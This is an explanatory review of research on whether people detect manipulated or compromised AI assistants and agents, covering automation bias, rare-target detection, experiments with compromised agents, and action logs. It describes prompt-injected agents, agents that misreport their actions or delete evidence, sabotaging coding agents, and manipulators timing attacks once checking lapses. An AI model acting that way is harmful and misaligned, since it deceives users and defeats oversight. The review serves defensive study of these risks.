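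The credibility experiments show how easily someone can use an assistant's voice to deliver their own answers. Gaiser and Utz made Alexa speak their false answers by using an Amazon tool for building simple apps, and Anderl and colleagues used a text-to-voice app. Neither team tested whether people can tell an outside developer's app from Alexa's built-in answers. If listeners attribute everything Alexa says to Amazon, any trust they have in the company also benefits unknown developers.

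A spoken source name can also mislead. *Amazon's Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes cases in which Alexa presented false claims as fact and credited them to organisations that had debunked them. Full Fact had reported similar errors earlier that month. Amazon said it was working on the problem, and the original questions no longer produced errors, but new questions still did. These errors were apparently accidental, but someone who controlled an assistant could deliberately attach a respected name to a false claim.

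This kind of misattribution is hard for listeners to detect. A reader who doubts a claim can open the cited page and look for it, but a listener who hears "according to Full Fact" has to remember the name, find the organisation's website and search it for the claim. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos suggest that users could ask "Alexa, how do you know that?" The reply would not verify the claim by itself, because it comes from the same assistant, but it would help if it gave a source that the user then looked up.

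### Links that listeners may not see

Some current products combine speech with a screen. Google says Search Live, a feature of its phone app, gives spoken answers while displaying links to web pages. Users can check these links, as they can with a text answer. But according to Google's *Have a real-time conversation with Live in Search*, users can also continue the conversation while using another app or with the phone locked, in which case they hear the answer without seeing the links.

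A listener could look at the links later, but would first have to unlock the phone and return to the conversation. Text users seldom open a cited source even when it is on the screen, so moving from text to speech may remove a safeguard most people weren't using. Those who do check sources would lose more. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who opened sources were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

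More than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), though this includes people who dictate a question and read the reply. In the system OpenAI launched in July 2026, one model handles the conversation, passes questions that need a web search to another model in the background, and then speaks the result. ChatGPT can show visual cards for topics such as weather and sport, but OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how users can see or hear which web pages an answer relies on.

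Gaiser and Utz recommend that voice assistants always name a source, or offer several answers and mention when they conflict. Their experiments partly tested spoken source names, and listeners found answers from less reputable sources less credible. Naming a source helps only when the assistant does so honestly and the listener recognises the name. None of the credibility experiments tested sending a link to the listener's phone, which would let people check the source without having to remember its name.

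### Deliberately slanted speech

The experiment closest to manipulation by voice used AI-generated podcasts instead of a conversational assistant. In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied 483 people's opinions on topics such as gun control and whether obesity is a disease. They made the podcasts with Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into a recorded discussion between AI voices. Participants heard a podcast and saw a page of search results on the same topic, in either order. The podcasts and the search results each came in versions that supported a position, opposed it or balanced both sides.

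People's opinions changed more when they heard the podcast first. This doesn't establish that speech persuades better than text, because everyone received both, and an earlier comparison of podcasts with search results found no significant difference in attitude change. Opinions also changed more on moderately controversial topics, such as the safety of mobile phone radiation, than on highly controversial ones, such as abortion.

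The study measured how listeners' opinions changed, not whether they suspected or identified a slant. The slant may have been audible to someone listening for it, since two of the researchers independently judged which way each of the 18 podcasts leaned and their judgments agreed closely. But they knew that the podcasts might be slanted and in which directions, whereas an ordinary listener would first have to wonder whether there was a slant.

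None of these experiments tested a current conversational assistant that was secretly steering its user. A spoken version of the bookshop experiment could test this. Researchers would give some people honest recommendations and others secretly sponsored ones, present both in speech and in text, and vary whether the assistant named its sources. They would also need to ask everyone, including the people who got honest recommendations, whether they had noticed any steering, to compare both hit rates and false-alarm rates between listeners and readers.

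## What research on monitoring automation found

When an agent books the Lisbon hotel, the traveller supervises the task instead of doing it. Human-factors researchers studied this change of role long before language models existed, often with simulated flight tasks, because computers had taken over much of a pilot's work. They measured whether supervisors noticed a machine's faults, not whether they noticed manipulation.

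Supervisors can fail in three ways. *Complacency* means looking too rarely at what the system is doing. *Automation bias* means accepting the system's output over other available evidence. Loss of *situation awareness* means no longer knowing what is happening in the task, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

Suppose the agent books the wrong dates. A traveller who should have opened the confirmation email but never did is complacent. One who opens it, sees the dates and assumes the agent had a reason for them shows automation bias. If the agent then crashes and the traveller has to rebook by phone without knowing which nights they have paid for, they have lost situation awareness. An experiment that records only that someone missed the error often can't show which of these caused the miss.

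### Watching a steady system

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on complacency. Forty people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

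After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. They could evidently see the malfunctions, so they most likely missed them when they were busy because other tasks competed for their attention.

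Someone who carefully reads a single hotel recommendation resembles the participants who had only one task, whereas someone who lets an agent book the trip while they write a report is more like those who were also steering and managing fuel. The result also suggests that a manipulated assistant would attract less attention if the quality of its ordinary work were consistent, even if mediocre, than if it varied.

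### Missed events and wrong advice

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the best-known experiment on automation bias, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the plane passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

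The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. Missing an event because the aid didn't announce it is an *omission error*, and following a wrong instruction is a *commission error*.

| Average per person | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
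| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one person with the aid followed none of the wrong instructions, and nine of the 39 people in the analysis followed all six. Skitka also gives this group's accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, but if they missed an average of 2.44 events, it was at most 59%. The gap between the groups is much too large for this discrepancy to matter.

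The aid still made people more accurate overall. With it, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the others. If people's behaviour stayed the same, an aid like this would have to fail on about a fifth of events before it did more harm than good. But this calculation weights every mistake equally, and a manipulator needs only a few failures if those failures involve a large payment.

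People made these mistakes even though they believed the aid was fallible. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They also tracked the target no more accurately than people without the aid, and found the work just as difficult. Those who made more errors tended to feel that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map. So a user who says that chatbots often make mistakes may still follow one when it is wrong.

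It is less clear why people followed the wrong instructions. They may not have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked and given more weight to the aid. The researchers recorded button presses, which don't show whether someone looked at the gauges, so some of these commission errors may have been complacency.

In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Skitka told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

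Only the training about the errors made a significant difference. Crews with that training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for crews who had to verify and 3.84 for crews who could verify but didn't have to. The "Verify" prompt had no measurable effect, which is discouraging for the standing chatbot notices that ask users to check answers. Having a second crew member didn't help either, although the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve.

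None of the remedies reduced the number of missed events. That makes sense, because a person can check a wrong instruction but gets no cue from the aid when it fails to announce an event. An assistant that leaves out the best hotels in Lisbon is hard to catch for the same reason. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that calling all such errors "over-reliance" encourages people to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause.

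### Losing track of the task

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied what happens when people have to take over from an automated system in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field. After the system failed, slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while working with the system. Endsley and Kiris think people most likely lost awareness because they had moved from actively working through the problem to passively receiving the result.

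This finding concerns recovery from a failure, but a manipulated agent doesn't fail in any obvious way, and nobody asks the user to take over. Still, someone who has compared a few Lisbon hotels knows roughly what a room costs and may notice that the agent has paid too much. Someone who delegated the whole search doesn't know what to expect and can't tell an inflated price from a normal one.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments to study how the degree of automation affects people's performance. The degree of automation rises when a machine does more of the work within a stage of a task, or when it takes over later stages, moving from gathering and analysing information to choosing and acting. Higher degrees of automation tend to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but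 they also tend to reduce situation awareness and make people perform worse when the automation fails.

Under this scheme, an assistant that lists five hotels with links has automated the gathering of information and some of the analysis. One that names a single hotel aloud has also made most of the choice, and an agent that books a room has taken the action as well. If the pattern Onnasch and colleagues examined carries over, users should cope worst when the agent fails. The difference that matters here is how much work the user hands over, since a spoken answer could also list five hotels.

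Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, doubt that findings like these can predict performance in complex work. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and that researchers should study them directly. An agent that browses the open web is less predictable than a panel of gauges. The trade-off is therefore a good reason to test agents, but researchers can't use it to estimate how much worse their users will do.

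### Why people miss rare targets

Most AI output contains no manipulation, so someone looking for it is looking for something rare. People miss a larger share of targets when those targets are rare than when they are common, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more breast cancers when cancer is rare among the cases they read. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that about 1% of all cases showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half of the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers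 in the laboratory.

Besides the difference in prevalence, the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues point out that this should have made them less careful, if anything. In a working clinic, the researchers could not have raised the share of cancers to 50% without readers noticing.

One explanation for the effect is that people raise their threshold for reporting a target when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that low prevalence raised the threshold by about 1.8 standard deviations. It had no consistent effect on sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other items. The estimated shift in threshold is probably too large, because smaller studies reported larger effects and more than half of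 the eligible results were unavailable. The pattern for radiologists and security officers did not reliably differ from that for novices.

Another explanation is inattention. The 2026 paper *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people's minds wander more often when targets are rare, and that they miss targets while this is happening.

The mammogram figures fit this idea fairly well. If the radiologists had only raised their threshold in the clinic, false alarms should have fallen from 27% to about 10% as missed cancers increased. If they had passed a fifth of the mammograms without properly looking at them, missed cancers would have risen to 30% and false alarms would have fallen to about 21%. The false-alarm rate in the clinic was 20%. But there were only 50 cancer-free mammograms, so this could be chance. Inattention alone should also lower sensitivity,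 which Caruso and colleagues did not consistently find. Both explanations are probably partly right.

A warning that manipulation is common might help users by lowering their threshold for suspecting it, but it would do little for someone who has stopped paying attention by the fortieth booking.

The prevalence effect may be weaker with AI assistants than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when researchers told people after every decision whether they were right. In low-prevalence searches, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. People using an AI assistant seldom learn whether an answer was steered, but they regularly get weaker reassurance, such as when a hotel booking goes through and the room is fine.

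The rarity of each kind of target may matter more than the rarity of targets overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise. Even so, a user who has learned to look for invented citations may miss an altered price, because manipulation takes many forms and each is rarer than manipulation as a whole.

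The security company Kaspersky describes one experiment that did involve attacks. Sawyer and Hancock had 33 students handle 300 emails each, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were malicious, depending on the student's group. Students were worse at spotting attacks when attacks were rarer. Each student in the 1% group saw only three, so if the groups were equal in size, that group's result is based on about 33 attacks in total.

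Because of this effect, a safety filter that removes most manipulated answers may make users worse at catching the rest, but it is still worth having. Suppose a filter reduces the number of manipulated answers in every 1,000 from 200 to 10, and the share that users miss rises from 12% to 30%, as it did with the mammograms. Users would then miss 3 manipulated answers instead of 24.

### When checking rarely makes sense

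Calling people complacent assumes that they should have looked more often, which a low detection rate doesn't establish. A person with three tasks may sensibly spend little time on an automated one that usually runs well, and will then sometimes miss a fault. The results of Parasuraman and colleagues partly fit this view, since people have good reason to keep watching a system that has periods of low reliability. To show that people looked too rarely, researchers need a standard for how often they should look.

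One such standard compares what a check costs with the loss it can be expected to prevent. A check pays for itself if

chance of manipulation × chance that the check exposes it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose that checking a Lisbon recommendation takes three minutes, which the traveller values at 1 euro. One recommendation in 100 is manipulated, a check exposes half of the manipulated ones, and following a manipulated one costs 40 euros. The check then prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.5 × 40 = 0.20 euros, so it isn't worth making. If following a manipulated recommendation cost 400 euros, the same check would prevent an expected loss of 2 euros, and skipping it would be complacent.

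This calculation treats each recommendation separately, but a check can also reveal that the assistant itself is untrustworthy. Suppose 1 assistant in 20 is manipulated and steers a fifth of its recommendations, so 1 in 100 recommendations is steered overall, as before. One check has a 0.5% chance of exposing such an assistant. If the traveller would otherwise have followed 100 more of its recommendations, switching to an honest one would prevent 20 losses of 40 euros, saving 800 euros. That adds 4 euros to the value of the check, making it well worth its cost of 1 euro. The check would break even with only 20 more recommendations to come.

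On these assumptions, a new user should check often at first and less often later. After ten checks that find no problem, the chance that the assistant is manipulated falls from 5% to about 1.8%, and further checks are less useful. Checking a reliable system less often over time can therefore be a reasonable response to experience, though an experimenter who recorded only the missed faults might call it complacency.

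### Faults and adversaries

The calculation is wrong if a manipulator can choose when to act. If a manipulated assistant gave honest recommendations the first ten times, it would pass all ten checks, just as an unmanipulated one would, so the chance of manipulation would still be 5% when the traveller stopped checking. In the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues and by Skitka, the researchers decided when the faults would occur and did not wait for participants' attention to drop. Skitka spread the faults over all eight flights, but a manipulator could wait until the user had settled into a routine.

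Random checks reduce the advantage of waiting. If the traveller checks one recommendation in ten at random, and a check exposes manipulation half the time, each manipulated recommendation has a 5% chance of exposure. After 20 manipulated recommendations, the chance that the traveller has caught at least one is 64%. A manipulator who wants only one large payment would still probably succeed, so every large payment needs a check.

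Unlike a random fault, manipulation also has to benefit someone, so it tends to push users' choices in the same direction. One expensive booking looks like bad luck, but ten bookings with the same hotel chain form a pattern. A single traveller may never make enough bookings to see the pattern, but an auditor who compares thousands of users could.

Errors were easier to check for in the flight experiments than they are when supervising an AI agent. Skitka's participants could check an instruction against gauges and a map that were always right and on the same screen, and they knew what a correct reading looked like. A traveller reading an agent's summary of its own work has nothing similarly reliable in view, and whoever manipulated the agent may have shaped the summary too. To verify the booking, the traveller has to check the hotel's own confirmation or the bank statement.

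## Whether people notice that an agent has been compromised

A compromised agent is one that someone has manipulated into working against its user, for example with a hidden instruction in an email it reads. The user can notice this only by seeing some sign of what the agent did, and agents differ greatly in how much of their activity they show.

### How much of an action the user sees

Suppose a traveller asks a compromised agent to book a hotel in Lisbon. The agent may report the hotel, the price and the dates. The traveller can then judge the choice much like a written recommendation, except that the agent has already spent the money. If the agent reports nothing, the traveller learns of the booking from a confirmation email or a card payment. Some actions leave nothing for the traveller to see. If the agent emails the traveller's passport details to a stranger and then deletes the message,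 the mailbox looks the same as before.

An agent's report can help users notice a compromise only if it is accurate. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws on 6,623 descriptions of agent failures collected from Reddit posts. About one in ten concerned an agent that misreported its own actions, such as claiming to have updated 15 files when it had left one unchanged. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests in which coding agents ran planted code. In 62 runs where this happened, the agent mentioned the security problem in its final report only 13 times, and in three of those reports it wrongly denied that the code had run. The agent had expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of the 62 runs, but a user who read only the final report would usually not have learned of it.

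In an account republished by the NZ Herald, a Washington Post journalist learned of an unwanted purchase from a credit card app. The journalist had asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery, then walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, the app sent an alert. The agent had bought eggs for about $31 including fees, but gave the total as $19.68. This was an error, not manipulation, but a similar alert could reveal a purchase caused by manipulation because it comes from the card company and not from the agent.

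Some actions give the user no such alert. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents, defined broadly to include chatbots and voice assistants. In one, an Amazon Alexa device recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The couple found out only because the employee told them.

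### From "is this safe?" to "is this done?"

People are usually wary of an email from a stranger that asks them to click a link. Li and colleagues argue that they are less wary of an agent because they chose it and gave it the task. Someone who has delegated a job acts like a manager waiting for a result, and thinks mainly about whether the job is done rather than whether it is safe. Once an agent has finished a booking, the traveller has little reason to ask whether it was safe.

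Li and colleagues didn't test this argument by comparing people who delegated a task with people who did it themselves, but Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison with 22 people in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a ticked box that shares personal data. Each participant completed eight tasks alone and watched recordings of the agent Operator doing the other eight. Participants could pause a recording, or skip it if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

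People who watched the agent avoided more of the manipulation but seemed to notice less of it. The avoidance rate was higher with the agent for ten designs, equal for four and lower for two. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did themselves. With about 176 tasks in each condition, this difference could easily be due to chance.

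The interviews help explain both results. Participants often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, which protected them even if they hadn't recognised the manipulation. But several looked only at the product the agent had picked. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then went back to the website and decided they were probably too small. Participants also lost nothing by skipping a recording, whereas a traveller who stops an agent still has to book a hotel.

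An experiment with programmers gives clearer evidence that people accept work that looks finished. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code contained an error that made an automatic check fail in some tasks and an error that the check didn't catch in others. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

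Participants readily found the errors when the check failed, but they fixed only 28 of 71 errors when it passed. They rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The study measured how well people spotted errors, not manipulation, but a saboteur would try to write code that passes the check.

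Suspicion also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the second figure comes from only six people. If the difference holds up, a manipulator would only need to wait for one task with correct code after a visible mistake.

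People care how an agent did the job, at least after they find out. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used a general-purpose agent for five everyday tasks. They regretted actions the agent had taken without showing them first, even when they rated the result as successful.

### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

Li and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on whether people notice a compromised agent. Their 303 participants were mostly frequent AI users, and 89% had a university degree. Each completed three of nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes, using realistic materials such as a working email program and a set of CVs. In the introduction, the researchers encouraged participants to concentrate on the task and didn't tell them that the study was about attacks.

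| Task | What the participant received | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letters | Finished letters | "Universität" in place of "University" |
| Hiring | A choice of the best candidate | Exaggerated qualifications for one applicant |
| Medical report | An assessment of a depression questionnaire | A dangerously high score for a patient who was not severely depressed |
| Code assessment | An evaluation of a job applicant's code | Flawed reasoning about its quality and security |
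| Web search | An answer with citations | Invented citations |
| Software library | A recommended package | The package was malicious |
| Secretary | A medical appointment and a flight booking | Details of heart surgery in the flight booking |
| Email | Replies to messages | Personal information sent to an attacker, and the messages then deleted |
| Travel | A comparison of ride prices | $10 added to a competitor's fare |

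In eight of the tasks, participants could have seen the attack's effect in the agent's output or in the booking. In the email task, the agent deleted the attacker's request and its own reply, but participants still saw the rest of its work. The agents always produced some visible output, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about actions that users can't see at all.

With only a static notice at the start, participants reported something odd 8.6% of the time, counting "Unsure" answers, and identified the problem 2.7% of the time. Their comments suggest why they missed the attacks. One was too focused on solving problems to notice any risk alerts, and another checked the first few results and trusted the rest when those matched. Li and colleagues argue that such habits reinforce each other until people hand over their judgement entirely. The comments are consistent with this,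 but the researchers didn't follow anyone long enough to observe it.

Before the tasks, about 76% of people said they often or always double-checked AI output, and a similar share felt confident they could spot problems. With the static notice, people who rated themselves highly on checking or confidence noticed attacks no more often than those who rated themselves low.

Li and colleagues also describe a gap between awareness and action. Participants rated the manipulated medical report as the most serious case, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed something wrong with it only 7.3% of the time. However, they gave this rating after learning about the manipulation from the questionnaire, so the two figures don't show that people knew about a danger during the task and failed to act on it.

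### Three kinds of warning

Each participant received one of three warnings. The static notice appeared once, at the start, and only 24% of recipients confirmed having seen it. The persistent reminder was an icon with a short warning beside every reply. The interactive alert appeared when the agent produced suspicious output and stopped the task until the participant acknowledged it.

| Warning | Noticed something | Identified the problem |
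|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| Persistent reminder | 20.0% | Between the other two |
| Interactive alert | 25.0% | 17.2% |

The reminder and the alert both did clearly better than the static notice. The share of people who noticed was only five percentage points higher with the alert than with the reminder, a difference that could be due to chance.

People who saw an alert might have reported something unusual just because they saw it. More people identified the problem when there was an alert, which suggests that many did learn what was wrong, though the alert's wording may have helped them. Such an alert also depends on software that recognises suspicious output, and in this experiment there was always an attack to find.

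The benefit of the alert varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Noticed with static notice | Noticed with interactive alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Travel | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this variation to how much work it took to check the agent's output. Participants could check a letter or a citation quickly, but checking a travel comparison or how the agent had handled a mailbox took more work. If this explanation is right, an interruption prompts people to check, but they find the problem only when checking is easy.

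The explanation is plausible, but the percentages for the alert come from about 20 people per task, because the alert group had 60 members who each did three of the nine tasks. The 50% for web search represents about 10 people, and each 15% represents 3. With 3 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The improvement in web search is too large to be due to chance, but the increases for email and travel could be. Under the alert, the difference between web search and travel is only just statistically significant (p is about 0.04), and it is one of many possible comparisons among nine tasks.

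The tasks differed in what evidence participants could see, as well as in how much effort checking took. An invented citation appears in the answer, but in the email task the agent had deleted the evidence. A participant who searched the mailbox thoroughly might still have found nothing, so missing evidence could explain the low rate just as well as the effort of checking could. In the travel task, the evidence was the competitor's real fare, which the agent's comparison didn't show. To separate these explanations, researchers could keep the attack the same and vary the evidence, for example by leaving the sent message in the mailbox for half the participants and deleting it for the rest.

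Warnings can also lead people who miss an attack to trust the compromised agent more. Among participants who missed the attacks, those who had seen reminders or alerts often reported that their trust in AI had risen. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

### What the percentages count

Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it seems to be a share of completed tasks. The tables list 183 people with the static notice, and no whole number out of 183 gives 8.6%. Those people completed 549 tasks, and 47 out of 549 is 8.6%. The other two rates also fit this reading. Across all three warnings, people noticed something in 128 of 909 tasks, or 14.1%. The share of people who noticed something at least once is higher, because each person completed several tasks. The researchers classified 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having noticed an attack.

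The group sizes are also inconsistent. In the text, random assignment produced balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99, but in the tables the groups are 183, 60 and 60. The percentages match the tables. Random assignment with equal chances would almost never produce such an uneven split, so the researchers must have assigned people differently than the text implies. If the groups took part at different times or came from different sources, some of the difference between warnings could be due to differences between the people in each group.

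A more serious limitation is the lack of clean sessions, which leaves the false-alarm rate unknown. People reported something odd, or were unsure, in 8.6% of attacked sessions. If they would have done the same in 8% of clean sessions, they could hardly tell the two apart (d' of about 0.04). If the clean-session rate were only 1%, d' would be about 1. In the bookshop experiment, 11.7% of people reported bias on a search page whose wording contained no clue to it.

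The results for individual tasks are a reason to take the higher false-alarm rate seriously. With the static notice, people reported noticing something in the email task almost as often as in the web search task, even though the agent had removed most of the evidence from the mailbox. Some of those answers may have been general doubts about the agent or complaints about its writing. The identification rate of 2.7% is better evidence of detection, because participants had to describe the actual problem.

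The timing of the questionnaires could also have affected the answers. Each task's questionnaire asked participants what they had noticed and then told them about the manipulation. If they filled it in between tasks, they would have been on their guard from the second task onward, and the rates would overstate how often unsuspecting people notice. If they filled in all three at the end, some may have forgotten oddities they had noticed earlier. The description of the procedure suggests that they did so at the end of the session, but the researchers also call these measures "during task".

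### Who noticed, and whether experts do worse

People who rated their trust in an agent's output as low noticed something wrong 23.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% for those with more trust. The gap was similar between people who found the output inconsistent with their expectations and those who did not. Li and colleagues treat low trust and attention to inconsistency as predictors of detection. But participants gave these ratings after seeing the output, so noticing the problem may have caused the distrust. Someone who spotted "Universität" in a cover letter, for example, would naturally rate the letter lower.

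Trust measured before the tasks is more informative, but the results conflict. The 85 people who noticed an attack started with slightly lower trust than the others (3.68 against 3.96 out of 5). But initial trust made no difference in a separate analysis of noticing rates.

Li and colleagues also report an "expert's paradox", in which technical experts noticed a compromised agent less often than other people did. With the static notice, experts noticed in 14 of 207 tasks (6.8%) and other people in 33 of 342 (9.6%). A standard test of this difference gives p of about 0.24. Experts also scored lower with the other two warnings, but combining all three groups only lowers p to about 0.17. Both tests treat a person's three answers as independent, which probably makes the difference look more certain than it is.

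The contrast looks starker in the coding tasks, where the numbers are even smaller. No experts noticed the malicious package, compared with 8.1% of other participants. In the code assessment, 9.1% of experts and 13.5% of others noticed the problem. These percentages fit groups of 22 experts and 37 others, which would mean that no experts and 3 others noticed the package, while 2 experts and 5 others noticed the faulty assessment. One more expert would have closed the gap in the assessment task.

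These figures suggest that technical expertise gave little protection, though they don't establish that it makes people easier to deceive. With the static notice, the plausible range for experts runs from about 8 percentage points worse than other people to 2 points better. People with a master's degree or doctorate were also less likely to notice than people with less education (4.6% against 10.7%). That difference was statistically significant, but education was one of ten factors the researchers tested.

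Expertise did help in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. The programmers were responsible for code that had to meet written requirements, so their knowledge was directly useful. Many of the experts in the study by Li and colleagues were working on tasks such as travel or email, where knowing how to program would not help them notice an inflated fare or a deleted message.

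In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), 94% of more than 100 developers who worked with a sabotaging coding agent failed to detect the sabotage.

### Actions that leave nothing to see

None of these experiments measured how often people discover a purchase or message that their agent didn't report. The email task comes closest, but its participants had two advantages over someone whose agent sends a message overnight: they were watching the agent do other work, and a researcher asked them about it soon afterwards.

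Incident reports show that such actions can happen, but not how often people miss them. Wang and colleagues counted 38 incidents in which users could not tell what an agent was doing, had done or was about to do. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. These counts leave out the most successful manipulation, because an action that nobody discovers can't appear in an incident database.

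Surveys of users also don't measure how often people notice failures. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced agent users descriptions of different failures and asked whether they had experienced them. People were more likely to report the kinds of failure they rated as easy to notice. Only 1 of the 14 people asked about exposure of private information said it had happened to them. Such exposure may be rare, but a person whose agent had silently leaked their data would also have answered no. Participants also tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice, but these ratings are opinions and don't show whether people noticed a failure when it happened.

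Two of the incidents Wang and colleagues describe involved deliberate manipulation. In one, an attacker got into the control panel of a trading agent and used deceptive prompts to make it move funds. Nobody noticed the pending instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency was gone. In the other, someone made a financial firm's agent export 45,000 customer records by disguising the request as routine administration. The system logged the export only after the data had left.

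Owners can notice that money is missing, but copied data stays where it was, so they may find out only if someone else tells them. The couple with the Alexa device learned of the recording because it had gone to someone they knew, but an attacker who receives stolen information has good reason to keep quiet.

To measure how often people discover actions an agent doesn't report, researchers could give volunteers an agent for several weeks and have it occasionally send a harmless message or make a small purchase without their knowledge. They would record whether each person found out, how long it took, and whether the clue came from the agent, a bank or another person. A comparison group whose agent did nothing unauthorised would show how often people wrongly suspect their agent. The volunteers would have to consent to some deception in advance, which might make them more watchful than ordinary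 users.

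## Whether action logs and approval requests make agents checkable

Most agents leave some trace of their work. An action log lets the user review the agent's steps, and an approval request lets the user stop a step before the agent takes it.

### The log as a citation

An action log lets people check an agent's report much as a citation lets them check an answer. If an assistant recommends a Lisbon hotel and links to a city guide, the traveller can compare the recommendation with the guide. If an agent reports that it booked the cheapest room, the traveller can use the log to compare that report with the pages the agent opened and the prices on them.

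The analogy breaks down over who wrote the evidence. The city guide usually existed before the traveller asked, and someone other than the assistant wrote it. A log often comes from the agent itself, so whatever made the agent misbehave may also have made the log wrong. Some kinds of record are easier to falsify than others:

| Record | Who produces it | How a compromised agent could falsify it |
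|---|---|---|
| Summary of the work | The agent | By writing something untrue |
| List of commands, screenshots | Software around the agent | By gaining control of that software |
| Hotel's confirmation, bank statement | Someone else | By hiding or deleting it before the user looks |

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automatic reviewer for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's comments or the output of its tools. The engineers removed the comments so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into approving a dangerous command, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. With the comments and tool output included, the reviewer did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. People who read a log usually do see the agent's comments.

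### A pizza order and two harder tasks

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a research system that controls a web browser. Its log describes every action, summarises groups of actions and includes screenshots. The agent's errors were unintentional, so the studies measured how well people spotted errors, not manipulation.

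In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. Participants working with the agent failed in 1 of 9 attempts to add a pizza to a restaurant's online cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The researchers scored generously, counting five of the ten recipe lists as successes although only one was fully correct.

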